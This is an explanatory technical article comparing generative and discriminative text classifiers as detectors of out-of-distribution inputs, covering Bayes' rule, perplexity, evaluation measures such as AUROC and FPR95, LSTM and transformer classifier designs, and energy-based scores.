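# Generative and Discriminative Text Classifiers as Detectors of Out-of-Distribution Inputs

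## What are the two kinds of text classifier, and what must an out-of-distribution detector do?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies use classifiers to judge the sentiment of reviews, sort documents by topic, filter messages and moderate comments. In a voice assistant or chatbot, the classifier identifies the intent behind a request. SNIPS, a public dataset for this task, holds about 15,000 sentences in seven intents, including GetWeather and RateBook. Suppose a user asks an assistant with those seven intents to "fix a pot of coffee". None of the intents fits, but an ordinary classifier will return one of them anyway. The request comes from *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019), for which annotators wrote examples of requests that a dialogue system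 could not handle. An out-of-distribution detector signals that a request lies outside the classifier's training, so that the assistant can decline it or pass it to a person.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Write x for the text and y for its label. A discriminative classifier models P(y|x), the probability of each label given the text, and contains no model of the text itself. Logistic regression is the simplest example. It represents the text as a list of features, for instance a 1 or a 0 for whether each word of the vocabulary occurs, and for two classes it computes

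P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + θ))).

Training sets the weights β and the constant θ to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The last step of a neural classifier is much the same. In the discriminative model in *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language systems) turns the text into a vector, and a linear layer turns the vector into one number per label. The softmax function then converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one.

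A generative classifier models P(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood, which is the probability of this text among texts of class y. It also needs P(y), the frequency of the class, which it can take from the class's share of the training set. Bayes' rule turns these into a probability for each label:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), where P(x) = Σ P(x | y) P(y), summed over all classes.

Suppose there are two equally frequent intents, weather requests and book ratings, and a request x has probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ among weather requests and 2 × 10⁻¹² among book ratings. Its marginal likelihood P(x) is the average of the two, 1.001 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability of GetWeather is 10⁻⁹ / (1.001 × 10⁻⁹), or about 0.999. The denominator P(x) is the same for every label, so a classifier that only has to pick a label can skip it, but a detector can use it to judge how likely the request itself is.

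The simplest generative classifier is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent given the class. P(x|y) is then a product with one factor per feature, and training is mostly counting. For a yes-or-no feature, Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, estimate the factor as (texts of class y with the feature + l) / (texts of class y + 2l). Without the constant l, often 1, a word that never occurred in a class would get probability zero and make the whole product zero.

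Ng and Jordan treat naive Bayes and logistic regression as a matched pair. Both compare a weighted sum of the features with zero, but in training naive Bayes fits the joint probability of texts and labels, while logistic regression fits only the probability of the labels given the texts. The prevailing opinion in 2001 favoured discriminative training. Ng and Jordan explain this by citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than solve a more general problem first. His advice applies to choosing labels, but the more general problem is useful for anyone who also wants to know whether a text is unfamiliar.

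Some recent systems fall between the two designs. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, call classifiers pseudo-generative if they are trained with a language-model objective but predict the label as a single token. One common version places the label after the text. It picks the label in one pass through the network, without comparing P(x|y) across classes, whereas a fully generative classifier needs one pass per candidate label.

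### Language models and perplexity

For text, P(x|y) comes from a language model, a model that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) by predicting each token from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability says that the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

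Conditioning every factor on the class y as well makes their product P(x|y). The usual naive Bayes classifier for text uses a very crude language model for each class, which ignores all preceding words. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network that takes the preceding words into account, in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

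The products shrink fast, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying. If a model gives the four tokens of a short request probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, the request has probability 0.0001 and a natural log-probability of about −9.2. An eight-token request whose tokens were just as predictable would have probability 0.00000001, and it would look far stranger only because it is longer. Perplexity removes this effect. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

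perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), where T is the number of tokens.

Both requests have a perplexity of 10, as if ten tokens had been equally likely at every step. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the raw probability of the sentence as a detection score, found it highly sensitive to length, and used perplexity instead. Their formula omits the minus sign, which makes it the reciprocal of perplexity, so a low score marks suspicious text.

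### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. An OOD text can differ from the training data in many ways. Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label y, and background features, which do not. A background feature b therefore satisfies P(b|y) = P(b).

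Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label. It typically occurs when a new class arrives, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. The pot of coffee is another example. Background shift is a change in topic, style or source that leaves the labels meaningful. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews from IMDB and then given book reviews from GoodReads will still find "best" and "beautifully" in the favourable ones, but it will see "book" where it used to see "movie". Real shifts often mix the two, and Arora and colleagues classify each by whichever dominates. They also assume that the two groups of features are independent. This simplifies the algebra but is doubtful for real prose, since "terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film and a complaint in a review of an airline.

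Detecting unfamiliar text is a different job from classifying it correctly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, use "OOD generalization" for the ability to label text accurately when it comes from a new distribution, which a classifier can have without a detector. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a discriminative transformer, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. It correctly labelled 93.8% of held-out SST-2 sentences and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. A detector that flagged the Yelp reviews would be right that they came from a different source, but it would mostly be sending people texts that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Flags would have been useful for the same kind of model trained on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because its accuracy fell from 90.1% on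 SNLI to 67.5% on RTE, a similar test from another domain.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers had the best accuracy on all five of its distribution shifts. This result concerns generalization and does not show whether P(x) would have revealed the shifts.

A classifier can also misclassify text that resembles its training data. For this reason, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate tasks. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) similarly distinguishes rejecting an input because it is novel, meaning that P(x) is low, from rejecting it because it is ambiguous between known classes.

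Gangal and colleagues study detectors that learn from ID data alone. They give two reasons why the alternative, collecting OOD examples and training on them as an eighth class, "other", is hard to sustain. First, the class is open by definition, so no collection covers the slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages that users produce. Second, the ID data grows with every new user and intent, so the OOD collection would have to grow in proportion.

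### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Let a higher score mean a more suspicious text, and take as the score the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Here are invented scores for ten texts:

- ID: 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 4.1
- OOD: 2.7, 3.3, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0

A threshold of 3.0 catches four of the five OOD texts and wrongly flags one ID text. Lowering it to 2.6 catches all five but wrongly flags a second ID text.

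AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text. The OOD text scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

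FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only five OOD texts, the threshold must catch all of them, which also flags two of the five ID texts, so FPR95 is 40%. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that anyone running a detector must choose one threshold, and will get the error rate at that threshold rather than an average over all thresholds. FPR95 and AUROC can also rank detectors differently. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, the detector with the fewest false alarms on one of nine kinds of anomaly did not have the best AUROC.

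AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD texts that the detector flags. Averaging the precision at each newly detected OOD text gives an AUPR of 0.85 for the ten texts. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD text is. If each ID score occurred ten times, AUROC would stay at 0.84 but AUPR would drop to 0.54, because the same false alarm rate would produce ten times as many false alarms. Such a drop is realistic for a service where nearly all requests are ID.

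Researchers disagree about which class to call positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, document the resulting confusion. Arora and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* treat the unfamiliar class as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, and so does the image benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). Under their convention, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023), ID is the usual positive class for text. The ten scores above show what the choice changes:

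| Measure | OOD as positive | ID as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUPR | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| FPR95 | 40% (ID texts flagged) | 60% (OOD texts accepted) |

Gangal and colleagues seem to calculate the false positive rate by the standard definition, although they describe it as the fraction of flagged inputs that are ID, which in the example would be two of seven, or 29%. One of their reported values is 100%, which would be impossible under that description because the flagged inputs include 95% of the OOD texts.

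FPR95 compares detectors on a benchmark, but setting its threshold requires OOD examples, which an engineer launching a new assistant may not have. Held-out ID text is easier to get. The engineer can score, say, 1,000 ordinary requests that were not used in training and place the threshold so that 50 of the scores lie above it. If later ID requests resemble these, about 5% of them will raise a false alarm. More generally, for a tolerated false alarm rate α, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) flags an input when its score lies at or beyond the 1 − α point of the scores from held-out ID data. The sampling error of the estimated rate is 0.7 percentage points for p = 5% and n = 1,000, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which *Fi-ImageNet-1k* applies to error rates on images.

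This procedure controls the rate of false alarms but not the number of OOD texts missed, which depends on what users send. Some benchmark results come from a different procedure. Gangal and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises F1, a balance of precision and recall, on a validation set. For SNIPS, that set contains requests from withheld intents already marked as OOD, so the F1 scores rely on labelled examples that a deployed system may lack.

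### How the question arose

The idea of judging a prediction by the density of its input is older than neural text classification. Smyth, who worked on the antennas that track planetary spacecraft, argued in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) that generative models are naturally suited to detecting novel data, while discriminative models have no built-in mechanism for it. He combined one of each, and the combined model assigned disturbances of unknown origin in the antenna data to an "unknown" state. A model without the generative part labelled them as one of the known faults. Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), used measurements of oil flow in pipelines to study how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a network's output. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues,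 2018) credits him with the now familiar proposal to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever the density is low.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a different kind of baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability that a classifier gives to its top label. A low MSP is a warning that the input may be out-of-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a detector does not strictly need a model of P(x). Yogatama and colleagues returned to P(x) in 2017, suggesting that it could help detect when a new class of text had appeared. Gangal and colleagues then tested it on dialogue requests and describe their work as the first use of generative classifiers for OOD detection. That could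 be true only for text, since Smyth had already tried a generative model on its own for the antennas. By 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues had also given a reason for caution by finding that some image models gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the pictures of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

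## How does a generative text classifier compute P(x), and why would it be low for unfamiliar text?

To compute P(x), a generative classifier needs P(x|y) for every class, and nearly all the computation goes into those probabilities. The 2017 model by Yogatama and colleagues is simple enough to follow step by step.

### The probability of a text under one class

Their model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it in a vector called the hidden state. To score a text under class y, the model repeats these steps at every position:

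1. It looks up the embedding of the latest word, a vector of 100 numbers learned in training.
2. The LSTM combines this embedding with its previous state to produce a new hidden state h, also of 100 numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old state survives.
3. The model joins h to the label embedding v(y), 100 numbers that represent the class.
4. An output layer gives every word w in the vocabulary a score, u(w) · [h; v(y)] + b(y, w). The weights u(w) are the same for all classes, while the bias b(y, w) is specific to the class.
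5. A softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities, and the model records the log-probability of the word that actually comes next.

The sum of these log-probabilities is log P(x|y).

Because the label joins the hidden state only at step 3, the hidden states are the same for every class. The label also adds the same amount to a given word's score at every position, whatever words came before. For example, the GetWeather label can raise the score of "rain" throughout a request, but it cannot raise it only after certain words. The model is in effect one general language model with a separate set of word preferences for each class, which makes it more similar to naive Bayes than it first appears.

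Yogatama and colleagues call this version the shared LSTM. They compared it with independent LSTMs, in which every class has its own word embeddings, LSTM and output layer. An independent model can learn how word order differs between classes, such as that "book" is usually a verb in restaurant requests and a noun in book ratings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a new class adds about 100,000 parameters to the shared model (a label embedding and a bias for each word) but more than 20 million to the independent one. The extra parameters brought no consistent gain in accuracy. On AG News, a four-class news dataset, the shared version reached 90.6% and the independent version 90.7%. The largest difference on any of six datasets was 3.2 points.

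Gangal and colleagues used a similar network for their dialogue requests, with 300 numbers in the hidden state and 20 in the label embedding. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) describes another, which computes a loss for the text under each class and picks the class with the lowest loss. Such a classifier needs only a final sum over the classes to compute P(x).

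### From class scores to P(x)

The sum over classes, written with logarithms, is

log P(x) = log Σ exp(log P(x|y) + log P(y)), summed over all classes y.

The quantity in the inner brackets is the joint score of class y, and M is the largest joint score. Programs compute the log of the sum as M + log Σ exp(joint score − M), because exponentiating the joint scores without subtracting M fails on long texts. The film reviews in the IMDb dataset average about 314 tokens. At a perplexity of 50, a review of that length has a log-probability of about −1,228, and e to that power rounds to zero in a standard 64-bit floating-point number.

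The sum contains K positive terms, one per class, and the largest is exp(M). It is therefore at least exp(M) and at most K times exp(M), which gives

M ≤ log P(x) ≤ M + log K.

Bayes' rule gives the exact distance. The probability of the top label is exp(M) / P(x), so

log P(x) = M − log P(top label | x).

Let M be the largest log P(x, y) over the labels y. Then log P(x) equals M when the classifier is certain of the label, and exceeds it by at most log K, when all K classes tie at probability 1/K. For the seven intents of SNIPS, log K is 1.95. SNIPS requests average about seven words, so summing over classes raises the score by less than 0.3 per word.

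For example, a classifier with two equally frequent classes might receive two eight-token requests, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For the familiar request, log P(x|y) is −18 under one class and −25 under the other. For the unfamiliar request, the values are −40 and −47, respectively.

| | Familiar request | Unfamiliar request |
|---|---|---|
| log P(x given y), better class | −18 | −40 |
| log P(x given y), other class | −25 | −47 |
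| Probability of the top label | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| log P(x) | −18.7 | −40.7 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 162 |

The top-label probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷) for both requests because it depends only on the difference of 7 between the classes. The marginal likelihoods, however, differ by a factor of e²², or about 3.6 billion. The classifier is right to choose the first class both times. The unfamiliar request has a low probability under both classes, but it is about a thousand times more probable under the first.

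*The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of this point. A softmax over the joint scores subtracts log P(x) from each, so the resulting label probabilities no longer contain it. Using a generative classifier as a detector therefore requires keeping the joint scores, or computing P(x) from them before the softmax.

A plain language model trained on the same texts without their labels also gives a P(x). Both models estimate the same quantity, so they would agree on every text if their estimates were perfect. With K classes, log P(x) is always within log K of the highest log P(x, y), so summing over classes contributes little by itself. If labels help, they must do so by improving the estimates of P(x|y). A model given the label "weather" can use it to predict a request's opening words, whereas a plain language model has to infer the subject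 from the words as they arrive. This advantage would probably be largest for short texts and small models.

Gangal and colleagues compared both kinds of model on their annotator-written requests. The plain language model had an AUROC of 0.954, and the generative classifier had 0.974. With the 12 intents merged into three broad ones, its AUROC was 0.976, so having some labels mattered more than having many. The comparison did not completely isolate the effect of the labels, because Gangal and colleagues kept the version of the plain model with the lowest perplexity on validation data but the version of the generative classifier that assigned labels best.

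### Why training lowers the probability of other text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one (*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, 2025). Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the training texts as probable as possible. Because the sum is fixed, raising their probability lowers the total probability of all other texts.

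A single training step shows how unfamiliar text comes to have a low probability. Suppose the model has processed "will it rain in" and gives the next word a probability of 0.30 for "London", 0.20 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "coffee", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other words. The training text continues with "Paris". A gradient step on the log-probability raises the score of "Paris" in proportion to 1 − 0.20 and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1 on the scores, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.38, while "London" falls to 0.19 and "coffee" to 0.0085. Other training requests have "London" in this position and raise its probability again, but none have "coffee" there, so its probability falls slightly at nearly every step. A request such as "fix a pot of coffee" contains several words that are improbable in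 this way, and its log-probability is low because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.

This is only a tendency, partly because a real network uses the same weights to make predictions in every context. A step that improves one prediction also changes others, and may raise the probability of text that never occurred in training. The detector depends on this side effect, because without it a weather request about a town missing from the training data would look as strange as a request for coffee.

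The training objective also contains no term for unfamiliar text, so a model can fit familiar text almost perfectly and still assign a high P(x) to a particular unfamiliar text. For example, mixing a model that fits familiar requests perfectly, weighted at 99%, with one that always produces the same irrelevant sentence, weighted at 1%, lowers the log-probability of any familiar request by at most about 0.01, a drop that would be hard to notice in training. But the irrelevant sentence then has a probability of at least 0.01, or a log-probability of at least −4.6, far above the −18.7 of the familiar request in the table.

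*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem with image data. The experiment modelled each class as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and covariance estimated from the training data. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with a trivial one made the model worse at describing familiar images but steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Better density estimation can therefore make detection worse, although the experiment does not establish how often this happens with text.

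### The held-out-class test on AG News

Yogatama and colleagues tested whether P(x) could signal a new class. They trained the generative LSTM on three of the four AG News classes, then computed P(x) for every test item, including those from the missing class. They did this once without class 0 and once without class 1, which are world news and sport in the dataset's usual order. The test set has 7,600 items divided equally among the classes, so each run compared 1,900 items from the missing class with 5,700 from the other three.

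In both runs, items from the missing class tended to have lower marginal likelihoods. All the items came from the same news collection, so the test was a fairly pure case of semantic shift. A difference in P(x) was more likely to come from the subject matter than from a change of source or format.

Yogatama and colleagues present only histograms as evidence. They report no AUROC, no error rate at any threshold, and no results for leaving out the other two classes. They also mention no adjustment for length, so if one class has longer items than the others, that could explain some of the difference.

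They propose using the result to detect that the data has shifted and the model needs an update, which is easier than judging single texts. Suppose the scores of familiar and new-class items follow bell curves of equal width whose means are half a standard deviation apart. A detector that judges one item at a time would have an AUROC of only 0.64, but the average score of 100 new-class items would typically lie five standard errors below the familiar mean. Scores with overlapping histograms can therefore be used to detect a shift in a stream of text, even though they are of little use for deciding which request to decline.

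### Which transformer designs yield P(x)

Transformers have replaced LSTMs, and in 2025 Kasa and colleagues compared several ways of turning a transformer into a text classifier. P(x) can be computed from only some of these designs, though they look similar in use.

The closest successor to the 2017 model places the label before the text. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, for example, a special token for the class replaces the usual start-of-text token. The model then predicts each text token from the label and the preceding tokens, so one pass gives the exact log P(x|y). Unlike in the shared LSTM, the label can affect how the model processes every later word, so the model can learn class-specific word order while still sharing its weights across classes. This also means that the model has to process the whole text again for each candidate label. Kasa and colleagues choose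 the label with the highest P(x|y). To get P(x), a detector also needs to multiply each P(x|y) by the frequency of its class and sum the results.

Makroo and colleagues explain that a label-first model represents the joint probability of text and label as P(y)P(x|y), while a label-last model represents it as P(x)P(y|x). A single pass of a label-last model over the text therefore gives P(x) from the text tokens and P(y|x) from the last position, with no sum over classes. This works only if the training loss covered all the tokens. If the loss applied to the label alone, the network still outputs numbers for the text tokens, but training has not fitted those numbers to the text.

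The label-last design is attractive for detection because learning P(x) has little effect on the classifier's accuracy. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compared training on the label alone with training on both the label and the text, using CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Accuracy on familiar data was 91.4% with the label alone and 91.7% with both. Training on both also gave the model a P(x), though the experiment did not use it for detection. This P(x) is essentially that of a plain language model, because the label comes after the text and can't help predict it. The labels affect P(x) only through the shared weights.

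A masked language model hides some of the tokens and predicts each from the words on both sides. Kasa and colleagues hide 15% of them in training. To classify a text, they append "The label is" and a blank, and the model fills the blank. The product of each token's probability given all the others is a pseudo-likelihood, which is not the probability of the text. In a language with only two texts, "San Francisco" and "Hong Kong", each equally common, each word is certain once its neighbour is known. Both texts therefore have a pseudo-likelihood of 1, though each has a true probability of 0.5. A pseudo-likelihood could still serve as an OOD score, but it measures how well the words fit each other and can miss how rare the whole text is. Computing it in full takes one pass per token, because the model must hide each token in turn.

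Text diffusion models learn to restore a text after random corruption, which in the version Kasa and colleagues used replaces tokens with blanks until nothing is left. Their training loss gives only a bound:

−log P(x) ≤ loss(x) + constant.

A low loss shows that a text is reasonably probable, but a high loss may only mean that the bound is loose for that text. A detector that flags high losses could therefore raise false alarms that an exact P(x) would avoid.

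| Design | What it yields about the text | Passes needed to score a text | Training time, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | Nothing | None available | 2–5 hours |
| Label first | P(x given y), and P(x) by summing | One per class | 5–10 hours |
| Label last, all tokens trained | P(x) | One | 5–10 hours |
| Masked | Pseudo-likelihood | One per token | 5–10 hours |
| Text diffusion | Lower bound on log P(x) | Several, at different noise levels | 5–12 hours |

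The training times are the ranges that Kasa and colleagues report across nine datasets, using eight A100 graphics processors.

### What computing P(x) costs

The 2017 generative models took much longer to train than the discriminative ones. On the smallest dataset, with 115,000 training examples, Yogatama and colleagues needed about two hours to train a good generative model and 20 minutes to train a discriminative one. On the largest, with 1,395,000 examples, the generative model took two days and the discriminative model six hours. The main cause was the softmax over a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, scoring a 50-word news item under one class requires 5 million word scores, whereas a discriminative classifier for AG News needs four label scores. Yogatama and colleagues note that approximations to the softmax speed up training, but that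 discriminative models still train much faster.

The table suggests a smaller gap for transformers, roughly a factor of two instead of six to eight. This comparison is loose because Kasa and colleagues trained the encoder for 30 passes through the data and the label-first model for up to 100, with early stopping. Small labelled datasets may also favour generative classifiers, which can do well with few labels.

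A label-first model needs a separate pass for each label, so an assistant with 150 intents would need 150 passes for every request. Kasa and colleagues point out that a server can run the passes in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* says that running such classifiers currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially for the diffusion models it uses on images. The shared LSTM needs less computation because its hidden states do not depend on the label. The program can compute them once and recompute only the final word scores for each class.

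P(x) also depends on how a server runs the model. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa and colleagues ran the same model on the same text and changed only the serving settings. Switching from 32-bit numbers to a less precise 16-bit format moved a class score of their label-first classifier by up to 0.56. If no class score moves by more than that, neither does log P(x). A shift of 0.56 is small compared with the difference of 22 between the two example requests, but it could change the decision for a text near the threshold. The possible error grows with the length of the text because the score is a sum over tokens, though dividing by the length offsets this. Padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had a larger effect. In their label-first and label-last models, the padding was on the left and shifted the position of every real token, and changing the amount of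 padding changed about one label in five. An engineer should therefore choose the threshold under the same settings as the live service.

There is also a privacy risk. Makroo and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a text was in the training data. They found that P(x) was distributed differently for training and test texts, which they attribute to memorisation. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones, the difference on AG News was 0.24 for a label-first model and 0.62 for a label-last one. This makes scores from the training texts a poor guide for setting a threshold, even though the test texts come from the same source.

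How much an attacker can learn depends on what the service returns. The strongest attack reached an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, against label-last models that returned only the usual label probabilities. It reached 0.95 when the same models scored the text once per label, which exposed the joint probabilities. Makroo and colleagues advise services to return probabilities and withhold the raw scores. A detector is compatible with this advice if it keeps P(x) on the server and returns only the decision to accept or decline the request.

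## Can a discriminative classifier tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A discriminative classifier costs less to train and run than a model of P(x), so it would be convenient if its label probabilities also revealed unfamiliar text. Dividing Bayes' rule for one label by Bayes' rule for another shows why they need not:

P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x) = P(x | y₁) P(y₁) / (P(x | y₂) P(y₂)).

The marginal likelihood P(x) cancels in the ratio of any two label probabilities. Because the label probabilities must add up to one, these ratios determine every P(y|x), so the label probabilities describe only how the known classes compare with each other. That is why the familiar and unfamiliar requests in the earlier example both had a top-label probability of 0.999.

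More training data would not remove the problem, because even the exact P(y|x) can be high for an unfamiliar input. Confidence can still detect unfamiliar texts that fall between the known classes. For example, a request that shares a few words with several intents may well get a low top probability, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee it.

### Scores computed from the logits

The logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) are the K numbers that a neural classifier passes to its softmax. Several OOD scores use the resulting probabilities:

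- MSP is the largest of them, and a low value is suspicious.
- Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, then takes the largest probability.
- Entropy, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), is zero when one label is certain and log K when all labels are equally probable. A high value is suspicious.
- Divergence from the training label frequencies, Σ P(y|x) log(P(y|x) / P(y)), measures how far the text moves the prediction away from those frequencies. A low value is suspicious.

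Liang, Li and Srikant used temperature scaling to detect unfamiliar images. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) tests that method with the temperature T set to 1,000. At such a high temperature, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, and the largest is approximately (1/K)(1 + (top logit − average logit)/T). The score then ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average, whereas ordinary MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logits.

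If all labels are equally frequent, the divergence is log K minus the entropy, and the two scores rank texts identically. If the frequencies are unequal, a fully confident prediction scores 4.6 for a label with 1% frequency but only 0.11 for one with 90% frequency. The detector may therefore flag texts simply because they belong to the most common class.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, uses the logits directly:

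E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)), summed over all labels y.

High energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The original definition also includes a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse in tests on images. The table below shows all five scores for invented requests to an assistant with three equally frequent intents.

| Score | Logits 8, 2, 1 | Logits 2, −4, −5 | Logits 7, 7, 0 |
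|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.500 |
| MSP at T = 10 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.401 |
| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Divergence from label frequencies | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Negative energy | 8.00 | 2.00 | 7.69 |

Each logit for the second request is 6 lower than for the first, and only the energy score separates the two requests. The energy score is also nearly the same for the third request as for the first, although the classifier gives two intents nearly equal probability for the third.

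### Does the energy score measure P(x)?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the density of the inputs. They argue that training raises the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum, and so lowers the energy of familiar inputs. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

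Across six sets of unfamiliar images, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% for MSP to 33.0%. (This experiment and the others below treat ID as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.) Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on the house numbers it fell from 0.919 to 0.910. Energy was therefore useful at one threshold, but these results do not establish that it measures P(x).

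A short proof shows that ordinary training cannot guarantee it. Add any function c(x) to every logit:

exp(f_y(x) + c(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x) + c(x)) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x)).

Adding c(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(c(x)). This factor cancels, so the label probabilities and the training loss stay the same, while the negative energy rises by c(x). Since c(x) can be any function, the negative energy can equal any function of the input, even the number of words in the text. Burapacheep and Li give a version of this proof. The same change is possible in real networks, whose last layer computes each logit as f_y = w_y · h + b_y, where h is the vector from the layer before. Adding one vector v to all the class weights w_y adds v · h to every logit.

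The usual training procedure settles this freedom in a way that has little to do with P(x). For each training text, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_y is (P(y|x) − 1)h for the correct label and P(y|x)h for every other label. These gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weights at its random starting value, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. (Optimisers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, do not preserve the sum exactly.) Once the sum is zero, the average logit is the same constant for every text, and

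−E(x) = constant − (1/K) Σ log P(y|x).

Energy is then, like MSP, a function of the label probabilities alone. It may still detect unfamiliar inputs better than MSP because it uses all the probabilities, not only the highest, but it contains no separate information about P(x).

### Training the logits to model the input

For energy to equal −log P(x) up to a constant, something must tie c(x) to the distribution of the inputs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, tried to do this through training. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, interprets the logits as joint probabilities of input and label that still need normalising:

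P(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and so P(x) = Σ exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Z is the total over all possible inputs and labels. Training maximises log P(y|x) + log P(x), where the first term is the usual classification objective and the second penalises a wrong c(x). Z has far too many terms to compute, so each update estimates its effect from samples. The sampler repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that lowers its energy, adding random noise at each step. The update then raises the energy of the sampled images and lowers that of the training images.

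JEM's density, P(x), was a weaker detector than the model's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability (MSP). For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.67 for JEM's P(x), 0.89 for its MSP and 0.93 for an ordinary classifier's MSP. P(x) was also worse than JEM's MSP on the other three test sets. JEM's classification accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. *No MCMC for me* (2020), a later attempt to replace the sampler, reports that training JEM with its default settings regularly diverged.

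*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that researchers have developed and tested these models almost exclusively on images. The sampler changes pixel values slightly at each step, but text has no equally small change from one word to another. An ordinary language model does not need the sampler, because its next-token probabilities already add up to one.

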